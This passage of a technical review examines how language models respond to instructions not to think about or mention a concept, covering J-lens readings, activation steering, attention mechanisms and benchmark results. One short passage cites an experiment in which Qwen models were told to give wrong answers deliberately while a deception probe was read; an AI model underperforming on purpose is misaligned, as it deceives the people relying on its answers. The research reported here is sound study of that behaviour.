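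If an instruction removed the concept from the J-space completely and left the remainder unchanged, $s$ would go from 1 to 0 while $r$ stayed at 1. The reading on the concept vector would fall by only 6.5%, even though the concept had disappeared from the J-lens. Conversely, a large change outside the J-space could barely change the J-lens reading.

When Claude was told to imagine JavaScript as Python, the instruction changed the J-lens readout but hardly changed the score of a probe that excluded the J-space, so one of the two parts can change without the other. Gurnee and colleagues saw the reverse with some text. A sentence actually written in the past tense raised the score of a similar probe for tense by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

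Claude can also use information that doesn't appear in the J-lens. When Gurnee and colleagues had it continue a passage with lines of regular width, it broke the lines in about the right place, though the lens showed no numbers. When they asked about the length of a line in the same passage, the lens showed numbers at 20 positions. So when a forbidden concept is missing from the J-lens, the model may still be using it in some routine way.

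There may also be representations that neither method measures. In a comment on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, an online post about the 25-model study, a reader argued that to obey "Don't think about bread", a model plausibly has to keep some record that bread is the thing to avoid. This record could lie in a different direction from the ordinary concept of bread, so the readings for bread would fall to the baseline even though the model was still keeping track of the topic. The researchers replied that this was possible. This explanation would also fit the experiment in which Claude needed an early representation of France to avoid naming it.

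### Why the irrelevance result may not have carried over

The difference between the J-space and the rest of the representation may explain the failed replication. The 14-model study used concept vectors, while the original result came from the J-lens. If calling a concept irrelevant mainly clears it from the J-space, a concept vector would detect only a small part of the change, and the irrelevance statement would appear to suppress the concept no better than a prohibition.

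This is an untested inference. The experiment with imagined properties used a different kind of instruction, and the 6 to 7% figure comes from Claude and might not hold for Qwen or Gemma.

Another, simpler explanation is that "don't think" left less room for a better wording to improve on it in the 14 open models than in Claude. In the open models, it already brought the concept close to the baseline. In Claude, it left the concept at about the rate of a bare mention, so the irrelevance statement could reduce it much further.

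J-lens readings support the simpler explanation. Kowalski and colleagues fitted a J-lens to 13 open models and checked whether the concept reached the top ten at the layer where it usually showed up best. It did on 76 to 99% of trials in nine of the models under the focus instruction, but on fewer than 10% of trials in 11 of the 13 under the prohibition. So in most of these models, the prohibition seems to keep the concept out of the J-space as well, and an irrelevance statement could add little there.

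However, the lens may miss faint traces. The two exceptions, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen 3.5 9B, were also the models in which the lens worked best under the focus instruction, so a more sensitive lens might have found traces in the others.

### Do the models simply differ?

The difference between the J-lens results is hard to explain by measurement alone. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about things like the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept reached the top five on nearly every trial. Kowalski and colleagues used a looser cut-off of ten, but at only one layer, and found the forbidden concept on fewer than a tenth of trials in most open models. Searching many layers, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would raise the rate in Claude, but probably not by that much. The prompts and concepts also differed somewhat, and no published experiment has used identical ones on both Claude and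 the open models.

If the models do differ, it isn't clear why. Size is an unlikely cause, since neither of the larger replications found that a model's size predicted how well it controlled a concept. Anthropic's training of Claude as an assistant is also unlikely, because the forbidden concept surfaced about as often in the base model.

Newer models seem to respond less to these instructions. Lindsey saw a smaller gap between "think" and "don't think" in the more capable Claude models. In the 25-model study, the newest model had the lowest overall control score in five of the seven families, while Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models, had the highest. The overall score also includes tests unrelated to suppression, such as thinking about bread only at the end of a sentence or only at a particular layer, which no model could do.

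Kowalski and colleagues suggest that control in newer models may have moved to places that concept vectors don't show, such as the J-space. Their J-lens readings give this little support, since the Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS 20B were the hardest to read with the lens too, even under the focus instruction. Anthropic could help settle this by running the prompts from the open-model studies on Claude. Outside researchers can't do this because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights.

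## Why "irrelevant" might work where "don't" does not

Telling Claude not to think about a concept left it about as present as merely mentioning it did, while saying the concept was irrelevant left it much less present. Most open models showed no such difference, because "don't think" alone brought the concept close to the no-mention baseline. The difference therefore needs explaining mainly in Claude, where nobody has yet tested an explanation.

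There are four main possible explanations for the difference. Obeying a prohibition may require monitoring, which keeps the concept available. A model may treat anything named in a prompt as useful unless told otherwise. The wording may mark some tokens as more worth attending to. Or the model may record that citrus fruit is a side topic it doesn't need, which is different from thinking about citrus fruit less. More than one of these could be true, because marking tokens is a way to carry out a decision, while the other explanations concern what the model decides.

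### Obeying a prohibition may take monitoring

To obey "Do not think about citrus fruits", a model may have to check whether it is thinking about them, which requires some representation of them. "Citrus fruits are irrelevant to this task" gives it nothing to check. Of the four explanations, this is the closest to Wegner's theory of thought suppression in people. It also fits the finding that Claude got worse at avoiding the answer "France" after researchers removed an early representation of France.

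But monitoring doesn't explain the levels in the copying task. Neither an irrelevance statement nor a bare mention gives the model anything to check, so both should leave the concept at about the same level, but the irrelevance statement left it well below the bare mention. The prohibition should raise the concept above the bare mention, because monitoring would add to the effect of naming it, but the two were about level. The prohibition may lower the concept and monitoring raise it again, but the two effects would have to roughly cancel out in two different tasks.

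Another difficulty is that the forbidden concept appeared about as often in the base version of Claude as in the finished assistant. There is little reason to expect a model that only continues text to check whether it is obeying anyone.

Monitoring may matter more when the model could easily mention the topic by accident, such as when describing the Arctic without a polar bear, than when it is copying a sentence.

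### Models may presume that a named concept is useful

People usually have a reason for what they include in a prompt. A model trained on many prompts would therefore benefit from preparing to use any concept a prompt names, even if no instruction refers to it. Telling the model that the concept is irrelevant removes the reason to prepare it, whereas a prohibition keeps the concept relevant to the task as something to avoid. This explanation fits both results in Claude.

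Several experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* support the idea that what a task requires affects what enters the J-space. In one, Claude read the same short passage after one of two questions. When asked for the next word, Claude supplied a suitable adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens lists. When Claude was asked what part of speech the next word would be, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern for other properties, including tense, tone and British spelling.

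A concept can appear in the J-lens even when the answer doesn't contain it. When asked for the first letter of the number of characters in a line, Claude answered "F", for "forty-six". Numbers appeared in the J-lens at more positions than when Claude was asked for the number itself, presumably because it had to hold the number to work out the first letter.

These examples involve concepts that the prompt didn't name. A closer parallel to the copying task is a prompt that showed Claude a series of choices between A and B, ending in A. It said that the latest outcome had made Claude either happy or sad, and asked Claude to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that suited the outcome was strongly present in the J-lens. Swapping the two strategies in the activations reversed Claude's choice. So a concept can be in the prompt, and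 even in the instructions, without becoming prominent. This is only one example, though, and the unsuitable strategy was a wrong answer, not an irrelevant topic.

If the presumption explains the effect, an irrelevance statement should work less well when the model has reason to disbelieve it. One experiment on open models came close to testing this. Researchers told Qwen3 14B and 32B to give wrong answers to some questions on purpose, then added "The concept of deception is irrelevant to this task". A probe for deception read about as high as before, or higher. This fits the presumption, because the task still required deception. But an explicit order to suppress the "deception features" didn't lower the reading either, so the result doesn't show that disbelief was the reason.

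### The wording may mark tokens as worth attending to

Lindsey proposed a mechanism in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* for the difference between "think" and "don't think". It depends on how an attention head sets its weights. At each position, the head computes a query vector $q$, and every position up to that one has a key vector $k_j$. The share of attention that goes to position $j$ is

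$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors.

Lindsey suggests that some heads attend to earlier words fairly indiscriminately, so any named concept influences the text the model writes later. This could explain why merely mentioning a concept has an effect. An instruction could then add a component to the keys of those words that makes these heads attend to the words more or less. If that component lowered the score $q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ by 2, a position with a small share of attention would keep about $e^{-2} \approx 14\%$ of that share.

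Incentives had almost the same effect as instructions in Claude, which suggests that any such marking responds to more than direct orders. Lindsey suspects that the marking developed for prompts that tell a model to talk about a topic, and that "think about" uses the same mechanism. The researchers who repeated the experiment on 14 open models also favour this kind of mechanism. They found the effect in a model with only 0.3 billion parameters and doubt that a model so small is aware of its own thoughts.

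Negating a statement about aquariums made little difference in Claude. Changing a promised reward to a punishment also made little difference when the condition was "if I think about aquariums", which depends on the user's thoughts, not the model's. "Citrus fruits are irrelevant to this task" is also a statement of fact, but it bears on what the model should do, which may be why it works when the other statements don't.

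However, word order is a problem for the simplest version of this idea. A transformer computes the key for each token from that token and the ones before it. In "do not think about citrus fruits", the prohibition comes first, so the keys for "citrus fruits" can mark them as something to avoid. In "Citrus fruits are irrelevant to this task", the model computes those keys without any information from the word "irrelevant". If the mark had to be on the name itself, the prohibition would work better, but in Claude "irrelevant" worked better.

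The mark could instead be on later words, such as "irrelevant" or "task". Or the queries could change, so that the model attends to different things while it copies the sentence. Lindsey gives the example of a mark on the tokens of the sentence the model will write. All of this is speculation, as Lindsey says, and nobody has identified the heads involved.

The J-lens may barely show a mark that repels attention, even if the mark's effect on "orange" is obvious. Gurnee and colleagues compared J-lens directions with the weights of Claude's attention heads. The directions connected strongly to the weights that determine what information a head copies, but less strongly to the weights that determine where it attends.

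### The model may record that it doesn't need the topic

The J-space contains descriptions of the task as well as its subject matter. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the lists included "thinking", "focused" and "imagery" along with "orange". When it was told to count to five, they included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. If Claude is told that citrus fruit is irrelevant, it might hold a description like "side topic, not needed", which could lower the reading for citrus fruit without removing Claude's record of it.

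The measurements in the copying task make this more plausible. The prompt said "citrus fruits", but the word that rose to the top under the focus instruction was "orange", an example the model had to supply. In the arithmetic version, the prompt gave 3² − 2 and the target was presumably 7. If Gurnee and colleagues counted only examples and answers as hits, a model that remembered the topic but did no further work on it would appear to have suppressed the concept.

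This could be another reason the irrelevance result didn't carry over to open models. Those studies measured the concept named in the instruction, such as bread, so they wouldn't have detected a change in whether the model went on to think of examples.

A simple start would be to check the J-lens lists for "citrus" and "orange" separately. Gurnee and colleagues also built an experimental "oracle lens", which describes an activation in short phrases. A phrase could distinguish thinking about fruit from noting that fruit doesn't matter, which a list of single words can't easily do. None of the nine published oracle lens examples includes an irrelevance statement.

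### A switch between the prompt and memory

There is better evidence about a related instruction, "Ignore the context". In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and then asked what the capital of France is. They added either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context", so the right answer was Paris in the first case and London in the second. They counted a model as correct only if it got both versions right.

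They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples of this task. They then ran it on both versions of a prompt and copied the outputs of the attention layers at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 reliably reversed the choice between Paris and London. But when the model answered "London", that answer became likely only after layer 24. The model therefore seems to select which source to use before it retrieves the answer from the prompt.

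Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction $u$ at layer 16 that represents this decision. To test it, they removed the instruction from the prompt, erased whatever the activation $h$ contained along $u$, and put in a fixed amount $c$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

Here $u$ has length 1. With $c = 6$ the model tended to follow the prompt, and with $c = -6$ it tended to answer from memory. Setting $c$ this way gave correct answers to both versions of 83% of items, compared with 95% when the trained model got the written instruction. The same direction worked for 73% of items in the ordinary chat version of Llama, without the extra training. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3 had similar directions.

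Llama versions that did better at the task also had a larger gap between the two instructions along this direction, with a correlation of about 0.91.

The result shows that an instruction to ignore something can work through a signal about which information to use, separate from the information itself. The explanations based on marking and on a record of the task require roughly this. The result also suggests that ignoring something needn't involve retrieving the unwanted answer and then suppressing it.

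Still, the switch applies to the whole context, whereas an irrelevance statement applies to one concept. "Ignore the context" also doesn't repeat the word "London", so it avoids the main difficulty with naming a forbidden topic. Because the measurements are from the last token, "London" could remain fully represented at earlier positions while the model answers "Paris".

### What an instruction to exclude a word contains

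Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, studied instructions that do name the unwanted word. They wanted to strengthen a model's response to an instruction by adding a vector to its activations. To make the vector, they ran the model on $N$ requests with and without the instruction and averaged the difference at the last token:

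$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{+} - x_i\right)$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ is the activation with the instruction and $x_i$ is the activation without it. The experiments used four small open models: Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.1.

Adding the instruction's vector worked as intended when the instruction was to include a word, but backfired for instructions such as "ensure the word $w$ does not appear in the answer". Multiplying the exclusion vector by the unembedding matrix gave the forbidden word a high score, so adding the vector made the model more likely to write that word.

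They subtracted the inclusion vector, which significantly reduced the use of unwanted words, whether or not the prompt also prohibited them. In one example, a model asked to explain a procedure without using the word "step" wrote "By following these steps". With the vector subtracted, it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide".

A simple way to understand this is to suppose that each vector has two parts:

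$$v_{\text{include}} = w + i, \qquad v_{\text{exclude}} = w + e$$

The vectors $v_{\text{include}}$ and $v_{\text{exclude}}$ share a part $w$ that represents the word. Each also has a part that represents what to do with the word, $i$ in $v_{\text{include}}$ and $e$ in $v_{\text{exclude}}$. Adding $v_{\text{exclude}}$ promotes the word if the effect of $w$ outweighs that of $e$, while subtracting $v_{\text{include}}$ also subtracts $w$.

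So an instruction to exclude a word leaves that word strongly represented just before these models begin to answer. This is a weak white-bear effect in the activations, because the comparison is with a prompt that never names the word. Evidence of a strong effect would require a third vector made from prompts that merely mention the word.

It also doesn't show that written prohibitions backfire. When a prompt contains a prohibition, the model's later layers can use the words "do not" to determine how the forbidden word affects the output. A vector added to a prompt without "do not" may supply the forbidden word but too little information about avoiding it.

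The same method would work well for studying irrelevance statements. If a model presumes that named concepts are useful, the vector for "The word 'step' is irrelevant to this request" should promote "step" less than the vector for a bare mention does. Subtracting the exclusion vector from the inclusion vector would also cancel $w$ and leave $i - e$, the difference between being told to use a word and being told to avoid it. Researchers could then check whether irrelevance statements move activations in the same direction as prohibitions do.

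More recent work on steering has focused on making models follow instructions in general. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes SpotLight, a 2025 method by Venkateswaran and Contractor that keeps a fixed share of the model's attention on the instruction while it writes. This helps the model follow the instruction, but too much emphasis can make the text worse, so the 2026 method adjusts the emphasis at each step.

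Applying SpotLight to prohibitions would test the marking explanation, because increasing attention to "do not mention sheep" also increases attention to "sheep". If the extra attention helped with irrelevance statements but not prohibitions, that would suggest the model uses attention differently for the two wordings.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most basic comparison that no study has yet run is between "Citrus fruits are relevant to this task" and "Citrus fruits are irrelevant to this task". The sentences differ by one word, so a difference in their effects would have to come from whether citrus fruits are called relevant. If monitoring were the whole explanation, the two should have about the same effect, since neither gives the model anything to avoid. The other three explanations predict a lower reading for "irrelevant".

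Another useful control would be to mention citrus fruits but call a different concept irrelevant, as in "Farm animals are irrelevant to this task". If the reading for citrus fruits still fell, the statement would probably be having a general effect, such as reinforcing the instruction to copy. If only the reading for farm animals was low, the effect would be specific to the concept named. Ramnauth and Scassellati used a similar control for prohibitions when they told a model not to mention flowers, but nobody has done this for irrelevance statements.

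Gurnee and colleagues found little sign that two concepts compete for space and lower each other's readings. When they told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals at once, each concept appeared nearly as often as it did alone. A concept and a calculation did interfere with each other. The answer to the calculation appeared on 72% of trials instead of 95%, so it would be better to use two ordinary concepts.

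Other experiments would test the explanations one at a time:

| Experiment | Result to look for | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the concept's early representation while the model writes a description where the concept would fit | More slips under a prohibition, but not under an irrelevance statement | Monitoring |
| Give an innocent reason for the mention, such as "The words 'citrus fruits' are left over from an earlier prompt" | The concept falls about as far as it does after an irrelevance statement | Presumption of usefulness |
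| Put the key word first, as in "Irrelevant to this task: citrus fruits" | The concept falls further than with the usual word order | Marks on the concept's name |
| Train a probe on many concepts to detect which one the prompt has called irrelevant | The probe identifies the concept even when its ordinary reading is near zero | A record of what the task doesn't need |

No published study has run any of these four either. The second and third need only new prompts and the existing J-lens, so Anthropic could easily run them on Claude. Outside researchers would first have to find an open model in which enough of the concept remains after a prohibition for a better wording to remove. GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen 3.5 9B are the obvious models to try first, since the J-lens still detected forbidden concepts in them.

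## When a forbidden word comes out anyway

Sometimes a model writes a word that its prompt forbids. This may be due to priming, meaning that naming the word made the model more likely to write it. Or the prohibition may have made the word less likely, but not by enough to keep the model from writing what was already a natural answer. The difference matters because rewriting the prompt so that it no longer names the word should prevent priming, but it won't strengthen a weak prohibition.

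Shailesh Rana, an independent researcher, tries to separate these explanations in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The second version corrects serious errors in the first, which, among other things, counted overlapping spellings of a word more than once, applied one step of the logit lens twice, and left out the formatting that Qwen expects around a user's message. Rana reran every experiment for the second version, so its figures replace the earlier ones.

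### How strongly the model expects the word

Each of the 2,500 questions has one natural single-word answer. Some are facts ("The capital of France is ___") or idioms ("Spill the ___"), and others concern everyday knowledge or surreal invented scenes. Another language model answered every question without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept a question only if the model's answer matched that word. The baseline prompt asks for exactly one English word. The prohibition adds a sentence such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." Qwen answered each question with a prohibition 16 times, giving 40,000 answers.

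Rana calls the model's expectation of the word its semantic pressure. This is the probability that the model would answer with the word if nothing forbade it:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v)\, P(\text{the word ends here} \mid v)$$

Here $v$ runs over the ways of writing the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", with or without a leading space. The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian".

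The higher the pressure, the more often the word appears despite the prohibition. The curve that best fits the 40,000 answers is

$$P(\text{word appears}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

where $\sigma$ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At a pressure of 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.674, which $\sigma$ turns into about 6%. At a pressure of 0.9, it is −0.466, or about 39%. The table compares the curve at the middle of each band of pressure with what Qwen did.

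| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Curve at the middle of the band | Answers containing the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17% | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 39% | 44% |

The curve looks too low for the top band partly because the average pressure there is above 0.9. The curve describes averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it, so pressure is a poor predictor of whether a particular prompt will fail.

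The prohibition helps a great deal in the top band, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why Negative Constraints Backfire". The word appears in 44% of answers when the prompt forbids it, and would appear in at least 80% without the prohibition.

### Raised, or not lowered enough?

To find out why prohibitions fail, Rana compared $P_0$ with $P_1$, the probability of the same word under the prohibition. For this analysis, a prompt counts as a failure if Qwen outputs the forbidden word when it always picks the most probable next token. That happened on 624 of the 2,500 prompts.

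| Effect of the prohibition on the word's probability | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 27% | 13% |
| Lowered it by more than 10 percentage points | 40% | 54% |
| Lowered it by 10 points or less | 33% | 33% |

Rana calls the failures in the top row priming failures and those in the middle row override failures. In an override failure, the prohibition has a real effect, but the pressure towards the word is stronger. In the remaining third, the prohibition has little effect. So nearly three quarters of the failures fit the view that prohibitions are too weak, and about a quarter fit priming.

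These shares depend on the mix of prompts, though. A word that starts with a probability below 0.2 can hardly become the model's top answer unless its probability rises, so failures there almost always involve priming. In the 62 failures in the lowest band, the prohibition raised the word's probability by an average of 41 points. A word that starts above 0.8 has little room to rise. Rana chose prompts to cover the whole range of pressures, so ordinary prompts could produce a very different split.

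Averaging over all the prompts in a band, both failures and successes, is more informative. Combining the published averages for the two groups shows that the prohibition lowered the word's probability by about 56 points in the highest band and raised it by about 1 point in the lowest. So when Qwen was unlikely to say a word anyway, forbidding it made little difference on average, but made the word much more likely on a few prompts.

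The definition of failure also inflates another of the study's main results. Among prompts in the same band, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by 63 points less in failures than in successes. But a prompt counts as a failure only if the word is still the most probable answer, so the prohibition must have had a weak effect on it. Rana acknowledges that part of the gap results from this definition.

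When forbidding a word raises its probability, this shows only a weak white-bear effect, because the baseline prompts never contain the word and, as in ReboundBench, no prompt mentions it without forbidding it.

### The last six layers

Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana used the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as though it were the last, to see where the forbidden word becomes likely. The word's probability stays near zero up to layer 21 and then climbs. The logit lens reads the earlier layers poorly, so the low probability there doesn't show that the concept is absent.

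In the highest band of pressure, the forbidden word's final probability without the prohibition is about the same for prompts that go on to fail (0.94) as for those that succeed (0.93). With the prohibition, its probability still reaches 0.86 in failures, but in successes it rises until about layer 25 and then falls to 0.22.

Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes every token position separately. Rana calculated how much the attention heads and the feed-forward network each add to the forbidden word's score before the softmax step. The table gives the contributions in the last layer for prompts in the highest band.

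| Outcome under the prohibition | Feed-forward network | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +9.66 | −1.18 |
| Failure | +12.43 | −0.78 |

The feed-forward network raises the forbidden word's score and attention lowers it, whether or not the word comes out. In failures, the feed-forward network raises the score by 2.77 more than in successes, and attention lowers it by 0.40 less. Adding 1 to a word's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so the feed-forward difference multiplies the odds by about 16 and the attention difference by about 1.5.

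Attention still matters, because the feed-forward network can respond to the prohibition only after attention has brought that information to the position it is processing.

Rana tested cause and effect with activation patching, running Qwen with the prohibition but replacing the last token's residual stream with the one from the baseline run, one layer at a time. Up to layer 17 this made almost no difference, presumably because later layers could still read the prohibition from other positions. Where the prohibition had worked, the replacement undid the suppression, raising the word's probability by 24 points at layer 26 and 38 points at layer 27. Where it had failed, replacements from layer 20 onwards mostly lowered the probability, by up to 15 points. Rana takes this as a sign that the prohibition had primed the word in those prompts.

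Layer 27 is the last layer, and only the conversion into probabilities follows it, so putting in the baseline activation there had to restore the baseline probability. The results from earlier layers are better evidence.

The 250 prompts in this experiment were also unrepresentative of the full dataset. Rana drew equal numbers from all five bands, so only about 25 of the 125 failures came from the highest band, compared with 438 of the 624 failures in the full dataset. In those 438, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by 19 points on average. The signs of priming probably come mostly from prompts where Qwen was unlikely to produce the word even without the prohibition.

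### Why attention to the word is a poor warning sign

Qwen attended more to the forbidden word than to the "do not" in front of it in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. One might expect this pattern if naming a word primes it, but because it was about as common in successes, its frequency in failures is not strong evidence for priming.

Version 1 of the study looked only at the failures, which is an easy mistake to make. A feature that nearly every prompt shares will turn up in nearly every failure, whatever the cause, so it is more useful to compare how often prompts fail with and without the feature. Based on Rana's figures, about 24% of the prompts with this attention pattern failed, compared with 32% of the few prompts without it, so the pattern was, if anything, associated with fewer failures.

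Prompts also failed more often when the prohibition raised the forbidden word's probability. About 41% of those prompts failed, compared with 22% of the others. A rise in probability is still a weak predictor of failure, because more than half of the prompts with a rise succeeded.

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of Meta's Llama 2, helps explain why attention is misleading. The model was asked to complete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" but was forbidden to use one word, which was sometimes the right answer, "California", and sometimes a wrong one, such as "Florida". On average, forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one.

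Even dividing the odds of a forbidden word by 1,000 may not be enough if the model gives the word a very high probability to begin with. A probability of 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1, and dividing those by 1,000 leaves about an even chance that the model will say the word.

Wang and colleagues split the smallest Llama 2 chat model into 1,057 components, nearly all of them attention heads, and found that 35 were enough to reproduce the whole suppression effect. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word about 20% of their attention on average, compared with less than 1% for the other heads. These ten mostly lower the probability of whatever word they attend to. Strong attention to a forbidden word can therefore be part of how the model suppresses it.

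The suppressing heads can also suppress words that the prompt doesn't forbid. When the prompt forbade the irrelevant word "floor", Llama correctly answered "California" 96.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues then changed the opening of the prompt from "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California", and the figure fell to 17.7%. The heads had attended to the added "California". In this case, mentioning a word made the model less likely to say it, which is the opposite of priming.

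### Repeating an answer that the prompt never names

A model can also fail to avoid a word that doesn't appear in its prompt. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be correct. But when a model had correctly answered the question without "not", it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

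The question about Spain doesn't contain the word "Madrid", so models can't be answering "Madrid" because the prompt named it. Models also repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, much as Qwen broke prohibitions more often at high semantic pressure. Some of these replies may not be failures of suppression. People seldom ask what is not the capital of a country, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake.

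Yoon and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's mechanism for avoiding the answer was still present when it failed, but weaker. One attention head in layer 31 attends to words like "Spain" and helps retrieve the answer. The negation cut this head's attention to those words from 36% to 9% when Gemma changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when Gemma repeated it.

Other parts of the model promote a replacement, and they tend to favour the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. A model whose usual replacement is "Paris" will therefore avoid the forbidden answer when asked for the capital of Spain, but repeat it when asked for the capital of France. Yoon and colleagues took cases where Gemma had repeated the forbidden answer and doubled the negation's effect on the neurons that promote replacements. The share of repeated answers fell from 100% to 59%.

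They then trained Gemma to make a larger correction when it was more confident in its original answer. The share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training and from 47% to 85% on other benchmarks, with little loss of general ability. Strengthening the correction fixed most of the failures, so they probably happened mainly because the correction was too weak.

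Yoon and colleagues also argue that the models suppress the original answer without using it to work out what to exclude. Their claim is at odds with the experiment in which Claude became worse at avoiding "France" after researchers removed its early representation of France. The two teams studied different models, and neither ran the other's test.

### How often models break a prohibition

In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), two open models played the party game Taboo in Italian. A player has to describe a word without using five closely related words printed on the card, so the forbidden words are ones a description would normally include. The table gives the share of descriptions that avoided all five words and any words formed from them.

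| Model | No prohibition | Prohibition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | 25% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | Between 25% and 34% | 97% |

This is good evidence that prohibitions work overall, because it covers complete replies and includes a condition where the prompt never names the forbidden words. Any priming from naming all five words was much weaker than the effect of forbidding them. GPT-OSS-20B is also the model in which Mann and colleagues found almost no rebound after distractor text, yet without reasoning it broke the rules in more than a quarter of its descriptions.

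Candussio and colleagues also left the forbidden words out of Gemma's prompt and steered its activations away from them, but only 56% of descriptions then followed the rules. Rana suggests avoiding the forbidden word in a prompt, for example by writing "Do not mention any cities" instead of naming Paris. Rana didn't test this. It might still help with priming failures, but in the Taboo experiment, naming the words worked far better than steering without naming them.

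Several benchmarks from 2026 include prohibitions among other kinds of rule. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 12 rules at a time for writing a short text. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for marketing emails and similar texts with up to 20 rules. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules near the start of a long conversation about a technical fault. The last two rows of the table cover the four models with separate results for each rule.

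| Prohibition | Test | Replies that obeyed it |
|---|---|---|
| A given word, as the only rule | Vasileva, 15 models | 98% |
| A given word, among eight or more rules | Vasileva, 15 models | 87% |
| A given letter, as the only rule | Vasileva, 15 models | 47% |
| Given keywords | Purpura and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Over 99% |
| Given keywords | Purpura and colleagues, five open models | 75% to 91% |
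| Superlatives without evidence | Purpura and colleagues, all seven models | 66% to 79% |
| The word "however", at turn 25 | Gamage, four models | 97% to 100% |
| Bullet points, at turn 25 | Gamage, four models | 10% to 100% |

The leading models rarely write a word the prompt forbids. But none of these benchmarks measured semantic pressure, so some of the high scores may come from words the models wouldn't have used anyway.

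Models do much worse when the rule goes against a strong habit. The word "however" is easy to avoid, but language models tend strongly to use bullet points in an incident report, the task at turn 25. Mistral Large 3 avoided them in 73% of its replies at turn 5 but only 20% at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B never used them in this version of the test, so training can overcome the habit.

Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade over a long conversation while requirements persist, and that difficulty doesn't explain this. But the ban on "however" held, and some requirements failed. Even at turn 5, Qwen 3.5 ended fewer than half of its replies with a required tag. In Vasileva's test, adding rules reduced compliance less for prohibitions on a word than for requirements to include certain words. Models obeyed each type of rule 98% of the time when it was the only one, but averaged over all numbers of rules,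 they obeyed the prohibition 90% of the time and the requirement 80%.

The strength of the habit seems to matter more than whether a rule is negative. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found the same pattern in programming. Models followed rules more than 99% of the time when the rules matched what they would have written anyway, and about 9 percentage points less often when they didn't. It also found that "use X" seemed easier to follow than "do not use Y", and suggests this is because a prohibition has to suppress code the model was already inclined to write.

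Letters are hard to avoid for a similar reason. Almost any paragraph of English contains most of the common letters, so the pressure towards each of them is close to 1. The prohibition did cause some of the failures in Vasileva's test, but only because the model was talking about the rule. In 210 of 5,267 cases, a model broke the rule by restating it, as in "no letter 'k'". In another 989, it declined to try and used the letter in its explanation.

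### Forbidding more than a word

Models are better at avoiding a forbidden word than at avoiding everything that goes with it, which is often what the person forbidding it wants. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes an AI companion that was told not to write poetically and given a list of forbidden words. Per character of text, the listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer than in passages it wrote without these instructions. But words about sounds and other sensations, which weren't on the list, were still about twice as common as in the messages of the people it talked to. The companion also still used ellipses in 13% of its replies, although the instructions explicitly forbade them.

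Leaving out a whole line of explanation seems to be harder still. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked models to explain something from a single perspective, such as the fall of Rome in economic terms. On the simplest questions, GPT-5 covered 93% of the requested explanations, but these made up only 44% of the explanations it gave. Many models were no more selective than if they had given every available explanation.

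Giving the models documents about only the requested perspective made their answers shorter and better supported by the facts, but on the simplest questions it hardly reduced the share of unwanted explanations. The questions asked for one perspective without forbidding the others by name, so it is unclear whether adding "do not discuss the army" would have kept the army out of the answer.

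## Whether irrelevance statements change answers and decisions

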